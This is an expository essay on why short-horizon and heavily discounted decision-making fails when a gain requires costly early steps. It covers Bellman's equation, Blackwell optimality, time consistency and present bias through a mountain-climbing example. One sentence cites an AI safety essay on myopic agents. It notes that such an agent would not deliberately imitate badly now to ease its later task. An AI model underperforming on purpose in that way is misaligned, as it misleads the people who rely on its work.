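# Why Short-Term Optimisation Fails When Things Must Get Worse First, and When It Still Works

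## The mountain example and the terms needed to describe it

Short-term optimisation means choosing, at each moment, whatever gives the best result over the next few steps and ignoring what happens after that. People, firms, game-playing programs and factory controllers all do this, mostly because looking further ahead is difficult or impossible. It often works well, but it fails when reaching a large gain first requires a period of effort that brings no benefit. Climbing a mountain is about the simplest example.

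The climb has four stages, each taking one period. The stages require 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of effort in turn, and reaching the summit brings a reward of 20 in the fifth period. Staying at the base requires no effort and brings no reward. The whole climb therefore has a net value of 20 − 10 = 10, compared with 0 for staying, so a climber who adds everything up should go. Yet in each of the first four periods, climbing looks worse than standing still, and the gap grows with each stage. This is a toy example, with numbers chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy.

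### States, actions, rewards and policies

The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects future rewards and options. The mountain has five states that matter: the base, three camps and the summit. The problem ends once the climber receives the summit's reward. In each state below the summit, the climber has two *actions*, climbing and staying. The *reward* is the number the climber receives for the period, so effort counts as a negative reward, −1 for the first stage and −4 for the last.

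A state must record everything that affects what to do next. If the last stage took 4 units of effort after a night's rest and 6 without one, "at camp 3" would no longer describe the situation fully, and the state would also have to record whether the climber had rested. It does not have to record the 6 units a climber has already used to reach camp 3, because they change neither the effort needed for the last stage nor the size of the prize.

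These ingredients, together with a rule for how each action changes the state, make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of decisions that follow one another. It is named after Andrey Markov, a Russian mathematician who studied chains of events in which what comes next depends only on the present state. The rule may involve chance. On the plain mountain it does not, since climbing from camp 2 always leads to camp 3. If a storm drove the climber back to camp one time in five, the problem would still be a Markov decision process.

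A *policy* determines what the agent does. The American mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, the method of solving such problems stage by stage. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), he first defines a policy as a sequence of decisions, then argues that a rule giving the decision for the present state is enough. In calm weather, "climb four times" and "climb whenever you are below the summit" produce the same ascent. In a storm, one failed stage leaves a climber with the fixed list stranded at camp 3, while a climber with the rule tries again. Lars Grüne, a mathematician at the University of Bayreuth, shows the same thing with a pendulum in FAU.tv's *Optimization-based control for large-scale and complex systems*, a lecture of June 2025. A controller swings the pendulum upright, a student pushes it, and the controller swings it up again, because its action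 depends on where the pendulum is now and not on a movement fixed in advance.

Control theory uses different terms. *An Introduction to Optimal Control and Recent Solution Strategies* (Grüne, 2025) calls the action a control input and assigns each moment a stage cost, and the controller tries to keep the total cost low. In these terms, the climb has stage costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and −20, and the change of sign makes no substantive difference.

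### How much of the future counts

Two numbers describe how much of the future enters into a choice, and it is easy to run them together.

The *horizon*, H, is the number of periods, counting the present one, whose rewards the agent adds up. Choosing with H = 1 is called *myopic choice*, and a climber who does this compares −1 with 0 and stays at the base. The *Planning Horizon* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* sorts agents by how far ahead they look. A dog will run to its owner when called, for a reward it gets only on arrival, but it plausibly doesn't act for goals months away, whereas people work now for next year's holiday. The textbook also distinguishes a planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead from one that looks as far as its destination, however many steps that takes, and ignores what comes afterwards. A climber who plans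 only as far as the summit is the second kind.

A planner with a limited horizon can make more than one plan. In the usual engineering practice, which Grüne (2016) describes in *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, the planner plans over a fixed number of periods, takes only the first step, and then plans again from the new state. This is called *receding-horizon planning*. The difficulty in the mountain example also arises with this method, as it does for a car that must drive around a mountain to reach its target.

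The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each period of delay. With γ = 0.9, the five periods of the climb have weights 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561, so the prize of 20 is worth about 13.1 at the base. Discounting can represent impatience, or the risk that everything will end before the reward arrives. It also keeps the total of an endless stream of rewards finite. For example, 1 unit per period forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

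*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that nobody had established that a fixed γ suits general use, for instance as a model of human preferences. The paper uses seven axioms of rational choice to derive a more general form, in which the discount can depend on the state and the action. A fixed γ of 0.9 is enough for the mountain example.

### Bellman's equation, worked from the summit down

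The most direct way to find the best policy is to list every possible sequence of decisions, add up the rewards of each and pick the one with the largest total. Bellman objects that this can take too much computation. A climb of 30 stages with two choices at each has more than a billion sequences, and he remarks that the size of such calculations "occasionally makes even a modern computing machine cringe".

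His way out is the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state that it led to. So there is no need to compare whole sequences. It is enough to know, for each state, the best total of present and later rewards obtainable from there, with later rewards discounted. This is the *value function*, V. Write r(s, a) for the reward from taking action a in state s, and s′ for the state that follows. Bellman's equation is then

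V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, using the action that makes this sum largest. Bellman's first version in the 1954 paper is simpler because only the final state counts. Rewards at every stage appear in his allocation problem, in which someone divides an amount between two uses. Each use yields a return and reduces the amount put into it, and the person then divides what is left in the same way.

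On the mountain the calculation begins at the top, where the value is simply the prize, and works down.

| State | Reward now | Calculation with γ = 0.9 | Value | Value without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | +20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Camp 3 | −4 | −4 + 0.9 × 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Camp 2 | −3 | −3 + 0.9 × 14 | 9.6 | 13 |
| Camp 1 | −2 | −2 + 0.9 × 9.6 | 6.64 | 11 |
| Base | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 6.64 | 4.976 | 10 |

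The table gives the reward for climbing on, but the equation also includes the option of staying. Staying has a reward of zero and only postpones the climb. At the base, waiting one period and then setting off is worth 0.9 × 4.976, or about 4.48, which is less than the 4.976 from setting off now. The same holds at every camp, so the best policy is always to climb at once. Without discounting, this argument fails, because starting today and starting tomorrow are both worth 10. A climber with no deadline could then put off the start for ever without any single day's delay looking like a mistake.

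On the way up, the immediate rewards get worse, from −1 to −4, while the values rise from 4.976 to 20. A climber who knew the values would hardly need to plan, because comparing one step up with waiting one period would give the right choice in every state. Bellman notes more generally that all the best policies can be found from the value function, and the value function from any best policy.

With chance, the only change to the equation is that the value of the next state is replaced by the average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The storm turns the climber back to camp 3 on one in five attempts at the last stage, and the effort of 4 is still spent. The value of camp 3 must then satisfy V = −4 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × V), which gives about 12.7 instead of 14, so the climb is still worth making.

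### Three reasons for staying at the base

Suppose somebody stays at the base for good. This is a bad choice by the calculation above, but we cannot tell from the behaviour alone what went wrong.

The climber may not look far enough ahead to count the prize. With γ = 0.9 and H = 3, the sum includes only the first three stages, which total −1 − 1.8 − 2.43 = −5.23. Staying gives 0, so the climber stays. The climber would value the prize highly, but it comes after the third stage and is left out of the sum.

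The climber may instead care too little about later rewards. If the whole climb is in view but γ is 0.5, the discounted penalties are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, the reward of 20 shrinks to 1.25, and the total is −2. This is not clearly an error, because by the climber's own weights the summit is not worth the trouble. Calling the choice bad means judging it by a more patient standard, which would itself need a justification.

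Or the climber may not know what lies ahead. Someone with a long horizon and γ = 0.9 who mistakenly believes that the summit's reward is only 10 will correctly calculate from that belief that the climb is worth about −1.6, and will stay put. A climber may also not know how to reach the summit, as in Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a learning program has to discover how to get a weak car up a hill.

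Strictly speaking, only the climber with the short horizon is short-sighted. But writers on machine learning often call an agent with γ = 0 myopic too, because it makes the same choices as an agent with H = 1. Both compare only present rewards. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI safety, uses "time-limited myopic" for agents that give later rewards no weight, and treats the trait as a possible advantage. Such an agent, if set to imitate a human, would never imitate badly now to make its task easier later. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) also applies the word to discount factors, judging them against the Blackwell optimal policy, a policy that remains best for every γ close enough to 1. On the mountain, that policy is to climb, and an agent with γ = 0.5 does not choose it. Blackwell optimality provides the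 patient standard that the word "bad" needed above, but it does not show that an impatient agent is obliged to adopt that standard.

Except in the extreme case, the climbers differ in what would change their minds. An accurate report of the prize would persuade only the misinformed climber. A large enough prize would persuade the impatient one. With γ = 0.5, the discounted costs total 3.25 and the prize is weighted by one sixteenth, so any prize above 52 is enough. No prize would persuade the climber with H = 3, because the prize arrives in the fifth period, two periods after the calculation stops.

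## How a short horizon or heavy discounting hides the summit

An agent with H = 3 leaves the summit's reward out of its sum, and so does an agent with H = 4. At the base, the agent with H = 4 compares plans that cover four periods. Climbing throughout gives −1 − 2 − 3 − 4 = −10, climbing one stage and stopping gives −1, and staying gives 0, so the agent stays. In the next period it faces the same payoffs from the same position, so it stays again, and it never climbs. Raising the summit's reward from 20 to 2,000 changes none of these sums, and the agent then gives up a net gain of 1,990 to avoid a first stage with a payoff of −1.

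With H = 5, the agent counts the prize and climbs.

Suppose somebody carries the agent with H = 4 up to camp 1. The summit's reward is then the fourth one ahead, so the plan adds up to −2 − 3 − 4 + 20 = 11, and the agent climbs to the top. (From camp 2 onwards, it could also rest for one period and still fit the reward into its horizon, for the same total, so we assume that it climbs when two plans tie. Any γ slightly below 1 would break the tie in favour of climbing.) An agent that completes the last three stages without help therefore refuses the first, which has the smallest penalty. From the base, it values camp 1 at −9, the total of the three penalties that follow, although it values camp 1 at 11 once it is there.

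### How large the loss can be

The point does not depend on the number 2,000. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove it generally in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. Their proof applies to any agent that scores every available action and takes the one with the highest score. They do not assume that the score is related to later rewards. The paper is about language models, whose step-by-step reasoning they treat as this kind of choice, and a later section describes their tests.

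Wang and colleagues start from a state in which the agent scores action a above action b. For any number M, they construct a deterministic problem in which neither action gives an immediate reward. Each leads to a state with only one available action, which ends the problem with a reward of 0 after a and M after b. The agent takes a because of its higher score and gets 0, while the best policy takes b and gets M. Since M can be arbitrarily large, the loss has no upper limit.

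The proof is short because Wang and colleagues can design the problem around the agent's preferences. It rules out a guarantee that covers every problem, but it doesn't show how common such branches are.

In their construction, the two first steps give the same reward, so the agent chooses between them by score alone. A myopic agent uses the immediate reward as its score, so for this case we can let the left branch give 1 unit at once. The agent takes that unit and ends up with M − 1 less than it could have had. For a longer horizon H, we can add steps without reward to both branches until M arrives in period H + 1. Every fixed horizon therefore has a problem of this type, and the mountain is an example for H = 4.

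Comparing more alternatives does not help either if the agent still ranks them by the same score. Wang and colleagues show this for beam search, a method that keeps the B best-scoring partial plans at each step and drops the rest. They add B + 1 decoy actions that score higher than the action that leads to M. The decoys fill all B places, so the search drops the good plan after one step. Looking further ahead does help. In the two-branch problem, an agent with H = 2 counts M and chooses the branch that leads to it.

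The loss is unlimited only because the reward is unlimited. If no single reward can exceed some maximum R, the possible loss depends on how long the problem lasts. Wang and colleagues also analyse a chain of segments, each with a good branch and a decoy. The good branch gives a reward of R one step after the agent's horizon ends, so the two branches look equally good to the agent, and its score breaks the tie in favour of the decoy. In a problem of L periods, an agent with horizon H can miss this reward (L − 1)/(H + 1) times, rounded down. With L = 101, that is 20 missed rewards for H = 4 and 10 for H = 9.

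### How discounting shrinks the prize

An agent that discounts but has no fixed horizon does count the summit, at a reduced weight. From the base, climbing is worth

−1 − 2γ − 3γ² − 4γ³ + 20γ⁴

and this is positive only if γ exceeds about 0.726. A larger prize lowers the threshold. With a prize of 2,000, the agent climbs if γ exceeds about 0.163, so even somebody who cuts a reward's weight by five sixths for each period of delay would set off. The horizon needed is 5 for either prize.

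| Where the agent stands | Smallest H with which it climbs | γ it must exceed, prize 20 | γ it must exceed, prize 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5 | 0.726 | 0.163 |
| Camp 1 | 4 | 0.658 | 0.106 |
| Camp 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.040 |
| Camp 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

The thresholds fall as the agent climbs, so an agent with a constant γ that leaves the base also reaches the summit. An agent with present bias may set out and then give up, as the next section discusses.

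An agent will climb for a prize beyond its effective horizon if the prize is large enough. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the effective horizon as the delay after which half of the total weight is left. For a constant γ this is ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which gives about 13.5 periods for γ = 0.95 and 2.2 periods for γ = 0.726. Yet an agent with γ just above 0.726 climbs for a prize four periods away, because the weights beyond the effective horizon are small but not zero.

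If rewards have a ceiling, they cannot keep growing to offset longer delays. Hutter remarks that for every effective horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. In his example, a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but certainly too short for chess.

### Choosing a safe discount factor

For any single problem with finitely many states and actions, some γ below 1 is high enough, but this doesn't guarantee that one γ will work for every problem. Such a γ exists because every problem of this kind has a Blackwell optimal policy, as David Blackwell proved in 1962. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof.

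For a fixed state, the value of following a given policy is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Only finitely many policies assign one action to each state, so there is a last γ at which any two of them change places in the ranking. A policy that is best just above that γ remains best all the way up to 1.

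Grand-Clément and Petrik call the threshold above which every policy that is best for its γ is also Blackwell optimal the *Blackwell discount factor*. It is 0.726 on the mountain with a prize of 20. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) adds that the range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy. The table above gives these intervals for the mountain. Below 0.2 the agent never climbs. Between 0.2 and 0.5 it climbs only from camp 3, between 0.5 and 0.658 only from camps 2 and 3, and so on until it climbs from everywhere.

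Dropping γ and maximising the average reward per period over an endless future would not have the same effect. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that the average ignores any reward an agent earns in a finite time. On the mountain, climbing and staying both average 0, because the prize comes only once.

The threshold for the discount factor γ differs from problem to problem. Denis illustrates this with what he calls distracting problems. An agent can stay where it is and collect a small reward r in every period. If it moves d steps away, it can collect a large reward R in every period, but the steps in between pay nothing. Staying has the higher discounted value exactly when r/R is greater than γ^d. With r = 0.01 and R = 1, the agent sets off if γ exceeds 0.631 when the distance is 10 steps, 0.955 when it is 100 steps, and 0.9954 when it is 1,000 steps. Denis notes that people usually choose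 a γ of around 0.9, often without giving a reason. In this example, 0.9 is high enough for 10 steps but not for 100.

Someone who knows d, r and R can calculate a safe γ. Denis proves that knowing only two of them is not enough, because whatever γ one picks, the unknown quantity can take a value at which the agent stays with the small reward. For instance, if only the two rewards are known, then for any γ below 1, a long enough distance will keep the agent at the small reward.

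A program that has to learn the values from experience can fail even with a γ above the threshold. Denis, who labels his paper a work in progress, tested a learning program on a small distracting problem, with γ set above the threshold of about 0.847 by less than one ten-billionth. All five runs ended with the policy that takes the small reward, after about 26 billion samples of experience. With γ = 0.85, all five runs found the better policy, after about 100 billion samples. His explanation is that the two policies have almost the same discounted value near the threshold, so a program that allows small errors in its values cannot distinguish them. The successful runs used a looser error tolerance, so the difference in tolerance does not explain their success.

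A safe γ can also come from rough knowledge of the problem's size. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) study two-player games, which include single-agent problems as a special case. Assuming whole-number rewards, they use the number of states, the largest reward and the common denominator of the transition probabilities to calculate a γ that is certain to be high enough. Such a calculation is impossible without limits on quantities like these.

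The resulting γ can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite earlier work on problems involving chance in which 1/(1 − γ) must be on the order of 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states. For 60 states that is about a million, so γ is roughly 0.999999. A γ that high also slows standard methods, because their computing time grows with 1/(1 − γ).

Setting γ below 1 can also be useful. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies language models rewarded for solving problems, where discounting favours shorter solutions. With γ = 1, the best policy maximises the chance of success, regardless of length. If γ is too low, the best policy gives up some of that chance to finish sooner. Suppose one method takes 10 steps and works nine times out of ten, while another takes 20 steps and always works. The reliable method has the higher discounted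 value only if γ is above about 0.9895. The paper recommends Blackwell optimality as the standard because it selects the shortest policy among those with the highest chance of success.

### A planning agent with ten discount factors

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested how γ affects a software agent's choices. The agent had an exact model of its environment, so ignorance could not explain a bad choice. In every period it could either take a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move one step forward, usually for no reward. The sixth consecutive step forward brought a reward of 1,000. The agent planned by simulating 10,000 possible futures up to 10 periods deep, and each run lasted 200 periods. The researchers repeated the run for values of γ from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1.

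With γ at 0.4 or below, the agent repeatedly took the reward of 4 and earned 792 in total. With γ at 0.6 or above, it always moved forward and collected the large reward 33 times, for a total of 33,000. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two. The search depth of 10 also mattered, because a depth of 5 would have excluded the reward of 1,000 from the calculation for every γ.

The sudden jump fits the theory, but it comes at a somewhat higher γ than the theory predicts. Going forward for six periods is worth 1,000γ⁵ at the start, and staying is worth 4(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵). The two are equal at a γ of about 0.36, so a perfect planner would already go for the 1,000 at 0.4. Lamont and colleagues attribute the erratic behaviour at 0.5 to a small difference between the two policies, together with the inaccuracy of the search. But by this calculation the difference at 0.5 is large,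 about 31 against 8, so the search is the likelier cause. An agent that samples futures at random will seldom try six forward steps in a row. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a low γ can make an agent miss almost all the available reward, but weaker evidence about how low γ has to be.

### When a longer horizon does worse

More foresight either helped or made no difference in all these examples, but it can also do harm. Suppose the summit's prize starts at 20 and grows by 1 for every period the climber waits at the base. It stops growing when the climber sets off, and nothing is discounted. The current size of the prize is now part of the state.

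An agent with H = 5 climbs at once, because starting now is worth 10 and waiting would push the prize into the sixth period, outside its horizon. An agent with H = 6 has room to wait one period. Starting now is worth 10 and starting next period is worth −10 + 21 = 11, so it waits. A period later, the prize is 21. Starting now is worth 11 and starting next period is worth 12, so it waits again. It never climbs and gains nothing, while the agent with the shorter horizon gains 10. Longer horizons do not help. An agent with H = 60 always plans to wait 55 periods and then climb.

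Each of these plans is good, and the agent with H = 6 would gain 11 by carrying out its first one. It never does, because its horizon moves forward every period, so it can always wait one more period.

An agent keeps postponing for ever only if waiting one more period always looks slightly better than acting now. If the prize also grew while the climber rested at the camps, the agent with H = 5 would give up 1 unit to reach camp 1 and then wait there for ever. If the prize stopped growing at 30, the agent with H = 6 would wait for ten periods, climb, and gain 20, twice as much as the agent with H = 5.

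An agent can keep postponing a reward even when the reward has an upper limit. Hutter describes an agent that can collect a single reward whenever it likes, worth (k − 1)/k if collected in period k, so the reward rises towards 1 but never reaches it. An agent that will live for a known number of periods waits until the last one and gets almost 1. An agent that lives for ever and maximises its total reward never collects, which Hutter sums up as "Immortal agents are lazy". He warns that a moving horizon can likewise produce agents that keep changing their minds.

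In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) analyse a similar reward, worth 1/2 if collected at once, 2/3 a period later, then 3/4, and so on. An agent with H = 2 always prefers to wait for the next period's reward, so it never collects one and earns zero. An agent with a constant γ eventually stops waiting, because the gains from waiting shrink while the discount stays the same. With γ = 0.9, it collects 3/4 after two periods.

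The two agents differ in *time consistency*. An agent is time-consistent if it still wants, when the time comes, to do what it planned earlier. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every possible environment exactly when the weights it later gives to the remaining dates are proportional to the weights it originally gave them. The agent with H = 6 doesn't meet this condition. In period 1 it gives period 7 a weight of 0, and in period 2 it gives period 7 a weight of 1, the same as periods 2 to 6. The agent with a constant γ meets the condition because every remaining weight rises by the same factor, 1/γ, each period. The economist Robert Strotz had shown in 1955 that if the weights depend only on the length of the delay, a constant γ is the only kind of discounting that is time-consistent.

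A fixed final date passes the test too. Suppose an agent counts every reward up to period 20 and none after that. On the mountain with the growing prize, it waits for 15 periods, sets off in the sixteenth, and collects 35 in the twentieth, for a net gain of 25. This works well, but somebody has to know the final date in advance.

In practice, agents with a moving horizon often discount as well, which can remove the problem. With γ = 0.9 and no limit on the horizon, the best policy on this mountain is to wait for two periods and then climb for a prize of 22. An agent with γ = 0.9 and H = 6 does the same, because the prize grows fast enough to outweigh the discount in the first two periods but not in the third. Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that an agent loses little by changing its plans if its weights are nearly consistent, so cutting off a constant γ at a great enough depth does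 little harm. They add that game-playing programs, which commonly search to a fixed depth, seldom seem to be seriously inconsistent, presumably because most games do not reward waiting in this way.

Hutter also considers weights that depend on the date rather than the delay, such as 1/k² for period k. These are time-consistent and give an effective horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age. Lamont and colleagues tried such weights in their environment. Their agent took the reward of 4 for about 100 periods, then went for the 1,000 more and more often, and earned 15,412 in total. The sampling is again the more likely cause of the slow start, which they attribute to a young agent's short horizon. With the weights they report, the first 1,000 is worth about 164 at the outset, against about 10 for six periods of small rewards, so the agent should have gone for it from the beginning.

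Lattimore and Hutter suggest that an agent that knows its horizon moves should treat its later selves as other players in a game. On the mountain with the growing prize, the agent with H = 6 would base its choice on what it will do next period. If it will set off then, it is better to wait now and gain 11. If it will wait again, the prize falls outside its present horizon, so it is better to set off now. This allows two stable patterns, in which the agent is willing to set off either only in odd-numbered periods or only in even-numbered ones. Either pattern gets it to the summit. Lattimore and Hutter find the same two patterns in their own example, and note that in general such patterns can differ in value, with no clear rule for choosing between them. They take this as a further reason to use time-consistent weights.

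The agents in the experiments by Lamont and colleagues did not reason about their later selves, and one of them postponed setting off for the larger reward for the whole run. It discounted rewards hyperbolically, so the weight it gave them fell steeply over the first few periods and more slowly after that. In each of the 200 periods, it planned to take the reward of 4 once more and set off for the 1,000 in the next period.

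## Why rising effort makes climbers start and then give up

If an agent with a constant γ starts the climb, it reaches the summit. People don't always finish what they start. They pay for gym memberships and stop going, or put weeks into a project and drop it, even though the costs and benefits haven't changed. Economists often explain this by *present bias*, an extra weight on whatever happens right now.

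In the usual model, a present-biased agent multiplies every reward and cost that is not immediate by a further number, β, between 0 and 1. The weights of successive periods are then 1, βγ, βγ², βγ³ and so on, dropping sharply after the present period and steadily after that. As time passes, the sharp drop moves with the present, so the agent may no longer want what it planned. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, they suggest, virtually everyone would prefer the seven hours, but on 1 April most people would be apt to put the work off. In the model, β applies to both dates in February but only to the later one on 1 April, so any β below 7/8 produces this reversal.

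### A climb that cannot be postponed

Suppose first that a climber who stops at any point, including the base, has given up for good. Set γ to 1, which leaves β as the only distortion. At the base, the climb is worth −1 + β(−2 − 3 − 4 + 20) = −1 + 11β, so the climber sets off if β exceeds about 0.091. The same calculation gives −2 + 13β at camp 1, −3 + 16β at camp 2 and −4 + 20β at camp 3. The β needed to continue therefore rises from 0.091 at the base to 0.154 at camp 1, 0.188 at camp 2 and 0.2 at camp 3.

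A climber with β = 0.17 values the climb at 0.87 at the base and sets off. Continuing is worth 0.21 at camp 1 but −0.28 at camp 2, so the climber turns back there after spending 3 units of effort. The effort of the third stage counted as only 0.51 units at the base but counts as the full 3 at camp 2, while the prize is still weighted by 0.17.

The table compares four ways of dividing the same 10 units of effort.

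| β needed to go on from | Stages of 1, 2, 3, 4 | Stages of 2.5 each | Stages of 4, 3, 2, 1 | Stages of 1.89, 2.25, 2.68, 3.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.091 | 0.2 | 0.286 | 0.159 |
| Camp 1 | 0.154 | 0.167 | 0.176 | 0.159 |
| Camp 2 | 0.188 | 0.143 | 0.105 | 0.159 |
| Camp 3 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.159 |

With equal stages, the thresholds fall along the way, so anyone who starts will finish. The climber with β = 0.17 stays at the base and wastes no effort. Since the total effort is the same, the rise in effort must cause the abandonment. Levelling the stages does not get anyone else to the top, because both versions require a β above 0.2. It only spares climbers who would have turned back. On the original mountain, climbers who are almost patient enough lose the most. A climber with a β of 0.1 loses 1 unit, while one with a β of 0.19 loses 6.

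A gentle rise in effort does not make climbers give up. Each stage's threshold is its effort divided by the undiscounted value of the state it leads to, which gives 1/11, 2/13, 3/16 and 4/20 on the original mountain. The thresholds rise only if effort grows faster, in proportion, than those values. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) work out how to divide a task so that the most people finish it, and their division makes all the thresholds equal. The last column of the table shows this division for the mountain. The final stage takes about two thirds more effort than the first, yet everyone who starts reaches the summit, including the climber with β = 0.17. If a population's values of β were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 84 per cent would reach the top. With the original stages, 80 per cent would, and another 11 per cent would start and then give up.

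We can judge the climber with β = 0.17 by its own preferences, whereas the earlier verdict on the impatient climber with γ = 0.5 relied on a more patient standard that the climber had no obligation to accept. At the base, the climber with β = 0.17 would value spending 3 units and turning back at −1 − 0.34 = −1.34, which is worse than staying. At camp 1, spending 2 more units and then turning back is worse than turning back at once. At camp 2, the past effort makes no difference. This climber therefore never prefers what actually happens to having stayed at the base.

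### Climbers who know their own bias

The climber with β = 0.17 sets off only because they wrongly predict their own later choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such a person *naive* because they believe they will still want to follow their current plan when the time comes. A *sophisticated* person has the same bias but knows that it will persist.

A sophisticated climber with β = 0.17 reasons backwards from the summit. At camp 3, the last stage would take 4 units of effort for a prize that then counts as 3.4, so the climber would turn back. Every earlier stage would therefore be wasted effort, so the climber stays at the base. A sophisticated climber sets off only if β is above 0.2, and then finishes. By foreseeing the retreat, the climber with β = 0.17 avoids wasting the 3 units of effort but still doesn't reach the summit, even though at the base they would value a guaranteed ascent at 0.87.

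### When the climber can start tomorrow

Most projects can start later, so suppose the climber can wait at the base or at any camp indefinitely without penalty. For a naive climber, starting now is worth −1 + 11β and starting in the next period is worth 10β, so waiting is better for every β below 1. With β = 0.99, the values are 9.89 and 9.90. The comparison is the same in every later period, so the climber never leaves the base. The agents in the previous section that postponed for ever had a moving horizon or a growing prize, but this climber does so even when counting the whole climb and a constant prize. An unbiased climber who does not discount is indifferent between starting today and tomorrow, so even the slightest bias makes the climber prefer to wait.

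In 1991, the economist George Akerlof described his own procrastination. He had a box of clothes to send to his friend and fellow economist Joseph Stiglitz, and each morning for more than eight months he decided to send it the next day, according to an essay in The New Yorker. In Kleinberg and Oren's version of his model, present bias multiplies the perceived effort of acting today by 1/β. Suppose that sending the box takes 10 units of effort, each day of delay adds a burden equal to 1 unit, and β is 0.9. Sending it today then feels like 11.1 units, while sending it tomorrow feels like 11, which is 10 for the task plus 1 for the delay. Every day, waiting seems better by about a tenth of a unit. After 240 days, the delay has added 240 units to a task that takes 10.

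Waiting becomes less attractive if delay shrinks the discounted prize, as it does on the mountain when γ = 0.9. A naive climber then leaves the base if β exceeds 0.668, but needs a β of 0.751 to go on from camp 1, 0.758 from camp 2 and 0.741 from camp 3. With β = 0.7, the climber completes the first stage and then waits at camp 1 forever. Going on from there is worth 4.05, waiting one period is worth 4.18 and giving up is worth 0, so the climber always intends to finish. This requires much less bias than the now-or-never climber's retreat at camp 2.

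In *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) distinguish these two failures. A person may reach a stage that no longer seems worth doing, or may still think it worth doing but keep putting it off. They use "procrastination" only for the endless postponement, which they consider the more serious danger because it can ruin projects whose benefits far exceed the effort they require.

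A sophisticated climber with β = 0.7 and γ = 0.9 reaches the summit. Before each stage after the first, they might like to wait one period, but they would rather climb now than wait two. They know their later selves will have the same limits, so they delay each stage by at most one period. This depends on there being a penalty for delay. With no penalty and no closing date, a sophisticated climber with a β above 0.2 cannot form a definite and consistent forecast of what their later selves will do. If they expect some later self to climb, they wait. If they expect no later self to climb, they climb now, but next period's self would have climbed for the same reason, which contradicts the forecast.

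*Doing It Now or Later* describes someone who must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. An unbiased person writes the report on the first Saturday. A naive person with β = 1/2 compares missing 3 now with missing 5 next week, which counts as only 2.5, and goes to the cinema. They make the same choice on the next two Saturdays and end up missing the best film. A sophisticated person foresees that if they wait past the second Saturday, they will wait until the fourth. On the second Saturday they compare 5 with half of 13 and write the report. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when the sacrifice comes before the reward, even a tiny bias can severely harm naive people, but can harm sophisticated people only a little.

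Sophistication can also make things worse. Suppose the person has a free ticket for one of the four films, so the reward comes first. An unbiased person waits for the best film, and a naive one sees the third film. The sophisticated person expects to give in next week, so they see no point in holding out and go to the worst film on the first Saturday.

### Why people choose the steeper route

*Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* models a two-stage project that, once finished, brings a benefit of v in every later period. Postponing a stage with effort c by one period reduces how much that effort counts today by (1 − β)c, but loses one period's benefit, which counts as βv. If γ is close to 1, a naive person therefore completes a stage only if c is less than βv/(1 − β), which is 9 when β = 0.9 and v = 1.

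The limit applies to each stage separately, so the total effort matters less than the hardest stage. With two stages of effort 8, the person finishes. If the efforts are 12 and then 4, the person never starts, and if they are 4 and then 12, the person starts but never finishes. O'Donoghue and Rabin's most extreme case is a project with a thousand days of effort 8 followed by one day of effort 16. A naive person could complete the first thousand days and never do the final one. On the mountain, the climber receives the prize only once, so v and the limit are both zero, and a naive climber with no penalty for delay never leaves the base.

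People who schedule their own work tend to leave more of it for later, which makes the effort rise more steeply. Suppose a task takes 12 hours over two days, with at most 8 hours on either day. A naive person chooses 4 hours today and 8 tomorrow, because tomorrow's hours count for less. If they put off any day's work longer than 7 hours, they do the first 4 hours and then keep postponing the other 8, though they would have finished a schedule of 6 and 6. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that a firm might do better to impose almost any schedule than to let its employees choose.

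A related example is a doctoral student who spends an effort of 20 to try out each idea and learn its quality, then needs an effort of 95 to turn one into a dissertation. The quality of ideas is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9999. A naive student with β = 0.99 tries between 15 and 16 ideas on average, about as many as an unbiased student, but finishes only 48 per cent of the time, while the unbiased student always finishes.

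O'Donoghue and Rabin show that someone who knows about their bias but underestimates it can do worse than both a fully naive person and a sophisticated one. Such a person may know enough to start climbing but still put off finishing. They would then waste the effort of the climb and miss the prize, whereas a fully naive person would have stayed at the base and lost only the prize.

### Kleinberg and Oren's graphs

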